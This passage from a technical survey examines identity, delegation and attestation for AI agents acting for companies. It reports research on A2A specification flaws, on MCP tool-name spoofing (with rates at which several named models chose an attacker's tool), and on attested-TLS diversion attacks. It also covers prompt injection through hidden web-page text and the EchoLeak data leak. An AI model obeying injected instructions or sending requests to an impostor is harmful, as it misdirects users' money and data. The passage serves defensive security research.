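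A running copy of an agent can identify itself with a certificate or a signed token. With a certificate, the copy also has a private key, and two programs that both have certificates can use mutual TLS. With a token, the copy sends its name after the handshake, as in an A2A login.

Otsuka and colleagues rated only SPIFFE and WIMSE "available", meaning ready for production, among the protocols they evaluated. They rated A2A and OAuth 2.0 "partial". But a SPIFFE credential doesn't specify what a program is allowed to do. It also comes from the company that runs the program, so the supplier can check A's certificate only if it trusts the manufacturer's issuing authority. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products in this area use incompatible credential formats and different authorities. A draft submitted to WIMSE would combine existing standards into a fuller design for agents, with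 two identities in each credential, but its security sections are not yet written.

### Keys held in hardware

Software can copy a private key as easily as it copies model weights. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running agent without tying it to hardware. In practice, a chip generates the key and signs on request, but never releases the key. If someone copies all of A's files to another machine, the copied agent can't sign as A.

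Such chips can often also sign a statement about the software running on the machine, a process called attestation. InterSAGE, a research design, uses mutual attestation, in which A and B each examine such evidence about the other before they work together. This gives B evidence about A's software, which A's name alone would not provide.

### Research designs and a network in use

SAGA, another research design, puts a central provider between the agents. Users register their agents with the provider, along with rules about who may contact them and one-time public keys for X25519, a widely used form of elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. If the rules allow A to contact B, the provider gives A one of B's keys. The agents use it to derive a shared secret, which protects a token that limits how long A may contact B. Like X3DH, SAGA relies on key shares prepared in advance, but it also controls access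 by deciding which agents receive them.

MAGIQ uses post-quantum cryptography to set up sessions between agents, and its designers give security proofs for the protocol. Unlike X25519 alone, post-quantum cryptography should keep orders secret even from someone who records the encrypted traffic and later gets a quantum computer.

Agents already use encrypted channels outside company networks. Researchers observed 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol network, which uses X25519 to agree on keys and AES-256-GCM to encrypt messages. AES-256-GCM also detects changes to a message, so it prevents the bit-flipping that threatens STS-ENC.

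### How they compare with Station-to-Station

The table covers the systems with enough published detail to compare. "Names" indicates whether the exchange ties the parties' names to the session key.

| System | Who vouches for identity | Signatures on key shares | Names | Key confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (1992) | Certification authority | Each agent signs both shares | Only in the certificates | Encryption or MAC under the shared key |
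| A2A over HTTPS, with a token | Certification authority for B's server, login provider for A | B's server signs the TLS handshake | B's server name; A's name comes with the token | TLS Finished messages |
| ANP's earlier encryption | Domain that publishes the DID document | Not given in the white paper's outline | Not given | Not given |
| X3DH, the basis of ANP's and AgentMesh's direct messages | In ANP, domain that publishes the DID document | B signs its own prekey in advance | Long-term keys enter the session key; names are optional | First message that decrypts, in each direction |
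| MLS, in ANP groups and SLIM | DID document in ANP; token, certificate or SPIFFE in SLIM | Each member signs its own share | All members' credentials | Confirmation tag |
| SPIFFE certificates with mutual TLS | Authority of the company running the program | Both sides sign the TLS handshake | Both certificates | TLS Finished messages |

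## Whether the owner of the key is the principal the agent acts for

The sales agent B learns from a sound handshake that the other party holds a certain private key, and learns the key owner's name from a certificate. B also needs to know who will owe the money if it accepts an order. When a person logs in to buy something, the key or password usually belongs to the buyer, but an agent's key often belongs to someone other than the buyer.

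Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent, A, from a software firm. An employee asks a planning agent for parts, and the planning agent passes the job to A. B could then mean any of four parties when it asks who it is talking to:

| Party | In the example | Why B might need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Running program | The copy of A that holds the private key | To cut off a copy that misbehaves |
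| Operator | The software firm | To decide whether to trust its certificates |
| User | The manufacturer and its employee | To send the bill, and to check who may order |
| Earlier agent | The planning agent | To trace an order that nobody wanted |

The certificate may contain only the software firm's name. If the firm also runs an agent for the competitor and uses the same certificate for both agents, B can authenticate every connection correctly and still credit the manufacturer's prepayment to the competitor.

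*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed login standard, similarly separates the company that provides an agent, the model, the running instance and the delegator, which is the person or agent whose authority the instance uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges users, operators, planning agents, sub-agents and tools in five layers. In this scheme, legitimate authority starts with a person, and every action should be traceable to what that person delegated.

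Many agents act as if they were the user, which hides these distinctions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. An "on-behalf-of" token identifies both the user who gave permission and the agent acting on that permission. B could then see that the manufacturer's employee authorised the order and that A sent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have begun to build such tokens into existing products.

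This works well for one step of delegation. Over several steps, mutual TLS authenticates each service only to its immediate neighbours, so a service further along can't identify the original caller. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a permission back to a person. No widely deployed token format carries a verifiable chain of delegation. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably check that each agent passed on no broader permissions than it had received.

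### Gaps in A2A that remain when the channel is sound

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for problems of this kind in the A2A specification rather than in any particular program. Language models turned version 1.0 into 929 formal statements, with human checks between stages. From the 283 statements that describe how an interaction proceeds, the researchers built a model with 37 states, such as a task waiting for input, and 76 transitions between them. They then had a language model search this model for ways to violate the specification's security goals.

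The attacker in this study is an authenticated participant that obeys every rule, and all parties switch on every optional protection, including signed Agent Cards. The study assumes that transport security works and doesn't analyze it. A stronger handshake would therefore not remove the problems it found, and the study doesn't show whether A2A connections are vulnerable to handshake attacks.

The search produced 17 candidate flaws, and an automated check accepted 16 of them. Three of the authors reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, set one aside as a duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the precision was 73.3% (11 of 15). For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the specification. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same kind of check.

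The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. A precision of 73.3% gives that score only if recall is 100%, so the score can't reflect any flaws the method missed.

The finding closest to the supplier's problem is that identity is lost when a request passes through several agents. Say A places its order through a broker's agent, which passes it on to B. Each A2A agent authenticates only its immediate caller, so B knows the broker but gets no verifiable record of the manufacturer. If B needs a further permission, its request travels back along the chain without identifying the agent that asked or the person it acts for. The manufacturer's employee sees a request that seems to come from A. A dishonest broker could keep the credential the employee supplies and use it for something else.

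A2A advises tying such a credential to the agent that asked for it, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that this is impossible if the request doesn't identify that agent. They propose that every request carry a signed token naming the original user and the whole chain of delegation. The resulting credential should work only at the intended service and only for the holder of a particular key.

Another finding concerns *contexts*, which A2A uses to group related tasks so that an agent can remember earlier approvals and preferences. The specification requires B to check who may see a task, but contexts have no owner. If another customer knows the identifier of A's context, it can add a task there. B may then use A's history to answer the other customer, whose messages also become part of the history B uses for A's later orders. This can happen even when B has identified both customers correctly.

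The proposed remedy is for B to record who created each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. The attack requires a valid identifier, so making identifiers hard to guess would help, but they aren't meant to serve as passwords.

The third and last finding the paper describes in detail is that agents write their own lists of skills. A signature on B's Agent Card shows who published the list, but not whether it is true. An agent that claims a skill it lacks can receive confidential data and return made-up results without breaking any rule of the protocol. The researchers suggest that a third party sign a statement linking the skill to the agent, its key and a period of validity. Clients would get the third party's key from their own list of trusted keys and ignore any key address in the card. The researchers accept that such a statement wouldn't cover what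 the agent does once it is running.

They checked all three findings with formal tools. In each case, a model with A2A's existing protections violated the security goal, and adding the proposed remedy removed the violation. They reported context injection and identity loss to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

The total of 11 flaws depends partly on what a specification is expected to cover. Lotfi and colleagues count a gap as a flaw even if the text vaguely leaves the matter to implementers. A careful supplier could already record who owns each context without violating A2A, so its agent needn't have that weakness. Identity loss is a stronger case for changing the protocol, because B can't recover a name that the broker's agent never sent.

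### When an agent chooses the wrong provider

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools such as databases and payment services. An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Tool names must be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. MCP doesn't require a tool to be tied to a verified provider.

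Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, tested in February what this means for a payment assistant. They connected it to a legitimate payment server and an attacker's server, both of which offered a tool with the same name. In each condition they ran the same payment task 100 times and counted how often the request went to the attacker:

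| How the client chose | What differed | Wrong server |
|---|---|---|
| First matching tool | Legitimate server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First matching tool | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match to the task | Legitimate description sounded more trustworthy | 0 of 100 |
| Best match to the task | Attacker's description sounded more trustworthy | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, random choice in a tie | Nothing, the descriptions were identical | 52 of 100 |

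The 52% is close to the 50% expected by chance because a script, not a language model, picked at random between equal candidates. The experiment shows that nothing in the protocol stopped the wrong server from receiving the request, but it does not measure how often real agents make this mistake.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, addressed that question in November with five language models. The legitimate tool fetched a dataset and stored it. The attacker's tool had either the same name or an unrelated one, and either a compatible schema or an incompatible one. Its description was unrelated, copied from the legitimate tool, or rewritten to sound officially approved. Each model handled ten wordings of the request five times for each of the 12 combinations, so the main experiment had 3,000 trials.

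The table gives results for five of the combinations. The first number is the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the number in parentheses is the percentage in which it asked the user for clarification.

| What the attacker's tool had | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (20) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) |
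| Same name and description | 0 (22) | 0 (0) | 0 (46) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Same name, compatible schema | 0 (22) | 28 (0) | 60 (22) | 12 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Same name and description, compatible schema | 6 (94) | 100 (0) | 84 (16) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Unrelated name, "approved" description, compatible schema | 0 (22) | 50 (0) | 42 (56) | 4 (0) | 20 (0) |

Copying only the name had almost no effect. With the name and description copied, making the schema compatible raised the average rate of wrong choices from 0% to 78%. In the last row, a tool with an unrelated name still misled four of the models some of the time, so giving every tool a unique name wouldn't solve the problem.

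Although half of the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool in every trial where the two tools had the same name, description and schema. A random choice should be right about half the time, so something else must have influenced the models' choices. The order of the list is one possibility, given how much it mattered in the February experiments.

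Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked the user, which prevents a silent mistake. But the user may have little more information than the model did.

The rates come from one harmless task in a test environment, and Anbiaee and colleagues don't regard them as a general ranking of the models' safety. Some results also depended on the names used and the number of tools offered. GPT-5.4's rate in the last combination averaged 25% across five different unrelated names, but ranged from zero to much higher. When the attacker offered ten tools instead of one with the same name and a compatible schema, Qwen3.7 Max's rate rose from 40% to 100%, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 28% to zero.

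The researchers recommend that the client's software enforce signed lists of tools and identifiers that include the provider. That seems right, because the models never had a verified provider name to go by. But the experiments didn't test such names, so they don't measure how well the remedy works.

### How these failures differ from an unknown key-share attack

In an unknown key-share attack, two honest parties share a key but disagree about who holds it. An MCP client has a separate connection to each server, and it may choose the wrong connection even if all of them are correctly labelled.

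| | Unknown key-share attack | Wrong provider in MCP | Identity lost in an A2A chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the channel | Two honest parties | The client and the attacker's server | Each agent and its neighbour |
| Peer's name on the channel | Wrong for at least one honest party | Can be correct | Correct |
| Where the error arises | In the name stored with the key | In the choice of tool | Between the caller and its principal |
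| Attacker can read the messages | No | Yes | Yes, if it is one of the agents in the chain |
| Names in the handshake prevent it | Yes | No | No |

In all of these failures, the cryptography works, and the attacker needs only an ordinary position, such as a customer's account or a server of its own. An honest party then connects valid evidence to the wrong name. Anbiaee and colleagues distinguish their case from a man-in-the-middle attack because the attacker doesn't touch the channel. In the February experiments, the client and the servers didn't communicate over a network, so there was no handshake to attack.

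In MCP, the wrong provider receives the request and can read it, which is worse for confidentiality than the attack on the supplier. Consistency, the guarantee that two honest holders of a key agree on each other's names, holds throughout. So a security proof for the handshake could be correct and still not cover this failure.

### Signed chains of delegation

One answer is to send B the missing permission along with the order. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token for this purpose, which works with both MCP and A2A. It consists of signed blocks, and each agent that delegates adds one. The manufacturer's order could go like this:

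1. The manufacturer signs the first block. It allows A to request quotes and order parts, spend up to $5,000, and pass the task on at most three times within the next half hour.
2. A adds a block that allows the broker's agent to order parts for up to $1,000, gives the reason, and signs it.
3. The broker's agent sends the token to B with the order.

B verifies both signatures and checks that A's block doesn't grant more than the first block. B then knows that the manufacturer authorized the order, even though B is connected only to the broker. After the job, the last agent can add a block that reports the result and the cost.

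Prakash tested the system with 600 simulated attacks, 100 in each of six categories, and it rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped the attacks in four categories: exceeding a permission, using an expired token, signing with the wrong key, and tampering. They did not stop delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated reason.

Prakash chose the test categories, and the two that ordinary tokens missed correspond to rules that AIP introduces. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how well it would resist an attacker looking for gaps in those rules.

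Delegation chains are at least small and quick to check. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying five takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two language-model agents, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran these tests on a single computer, so they don't measure delays between companies.

According to Prakash, the token doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it has, agents from colluding within their limits, or the final report of the result from being false. The spending limit also applies to each token separately. B doesn't learn what the broker has spent elsewhere, so the manufacturer's software has to keep the running total. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in this field.

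Other designs differ mainly in who signs each link and how an owner can cancel a permission:

- *HDP* (2026) also has every signature cover all earlier steps, but its first version signs them all with the issuer's key. The signatures therefore can't prove which agent extended the chain. Separate keys are planned for the next version.
- *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares chains in which only the receiving side signs a link with a design in which both sides sign. If someone steals the receiving side's key, they can claim in the simpler chains that another company delegated to it. They can't do this if the other company must also sign.
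- *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks at every step, each time, whether anyone has cancelled the permission. AIP mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

A more basic objection to all of these systems is that B can check that an order is within the signed limits, but not that it is what the employee meant. The employee may have asked for "whatever we need for next month", which software has to turn into a list of permitted operations and amounts. Each agent along the way may also pass on only part of the original request. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting action as authenticated but "semantically detached" from what the person authorised.

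### Tokens tied to a key

A chain of signatures shows who received a permission, but anyone who copies the token may be able to present it. Prakash acknowledges that AIP's token alone doesn't prevent reuse before it expires, and relies on TLS or similar measures for that.

A token tied to a key works only with a signature from that key. Otsuka and colleagues describe one design, from a draft for the IETF's workload identity group, in which an agent signs fresh data for every request, including the address it is calling, the kind of request, the time and a value it uses only once. If the broker copied A's token from a message, it couldn't make the next signature. Lotfi and colleagues recommend DPoP, an existing standard for such signatures, or mutual TLS to protect credentials in A2A chains. Channel binding is similar but ties a login to one connection, whereas a token tied to a key can remain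 valid across many.

This protects against theft of the token, but not against an attacker who controls the program that uses the key, because that attacker can have the program sign anything without copying the key. Surapani and colleagues add that possession of a key doesn't show that a language model chose an action for an authorised purpose.

### Attesting the software behind the key

B might also want evidence that the key belongs to the purchasing software it expects and not to an altered copy. Attestation can supply this as a report signed by the machine's hardware. Some processors also run the program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that B can check this report before it sends confidential data or accepts a delegated result. This guards against, for example, a dishonest cloud provider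 that could otherwise read A's memory or change its messages.

What such a report proves depends on what it covers. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE workload credentials identify the running container, not the model inside it. A company could build a good reputation under a valid identifier and then quietly switch models. They propose linking the identifier to a hash of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with the behaviour expected of that model. Because the same model can behave differently on the same input, this comparison probably gives B weaker evidence than a signature does.

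Attestation can also reintroduce a problem very similar to the unknown key-share attack. Some protocols, known as attested TLS, add attestation reports to the TLS handshake. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard, in which the server sends its report in place of the usual certificate. The report identifies the software the server is running, but not whose server it is. Using formal analysis, the paper found that an attacker could divert the connection to a different server in both protocols, and it attributes the confusion to ambiguous notions of identity. Misbinding attacks against Bluetooth pairing, which Aura also worked on, similarly left the user with a secure channel to the wrong device.

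The attacker needs more here than in the attacks on STS. According to the IETF's draft on attestation security, *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker must have obtained the attestation key of a machine, which can be any machine in the world. The draft adds that researchers have since exploited the weakness in practice. A newer version links the attack to attestation reports that don't identify the specific hardware.

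Even a valid report about the right software may not describe the machine that receives the data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes cases in which a client sends its secret to a receiver that the attacker can read, while the genuine service still processes the request. The client gets a correct answer, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

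*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that stronger designs include the server's certificate in the signed report, so the attacker would also need a private key from inside the protected area. It proposes adding proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation that can prevent physical attacks. A system designed to rely only on evidence about software would then also rely on the names of organisations.

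For a chain of agents, B would need evidence about every machine in the chain. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem, and found no established system that combines the existing parts to protect a whole agent. Protection also usually stops at the agent's own machine and doesn't cover its tools or outside data sources.

### When the authenticated agent has been manipulated

Suppose everything so far works, so A holds its own key, runs the expected software, and presents a valid permission from the manufacturer. While comparing suppliers, A reads a web page that contains hidden instructions to order something else, an attack called prompt injection. A then signs the wrong order with its own key, and B has no cryptographic reason to refuse it.

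Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The attacker didn't need to steal Copilot's credentials, because Copilot already had access to the data.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, an old term for a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority. Here, whoever wrote the hidden text has no right to spend the manufacturer's money, so they try to get A, which has that right, to spend it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend that separate software check every action before it happens, and treat the model's choice as a request that it may refuse. The software should also consider where the instructions came from. An order based on a stranger's web page would then need more scrutiny than one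 based on the employee's own words, even if both are within A's limits.

The manufacturer could also require a person's approval. Otsuka and colleagues describe CIBA, an OpenID standard that sends an approval request to the user's own device, even if the user last spoke to the agent hours ago. They doubt that this can keep up with agents acting at machine speed. CIBA seems workable for a large prepayment if the employee can see the supplier, the goods and the amount, not just A's request for permission to continue.
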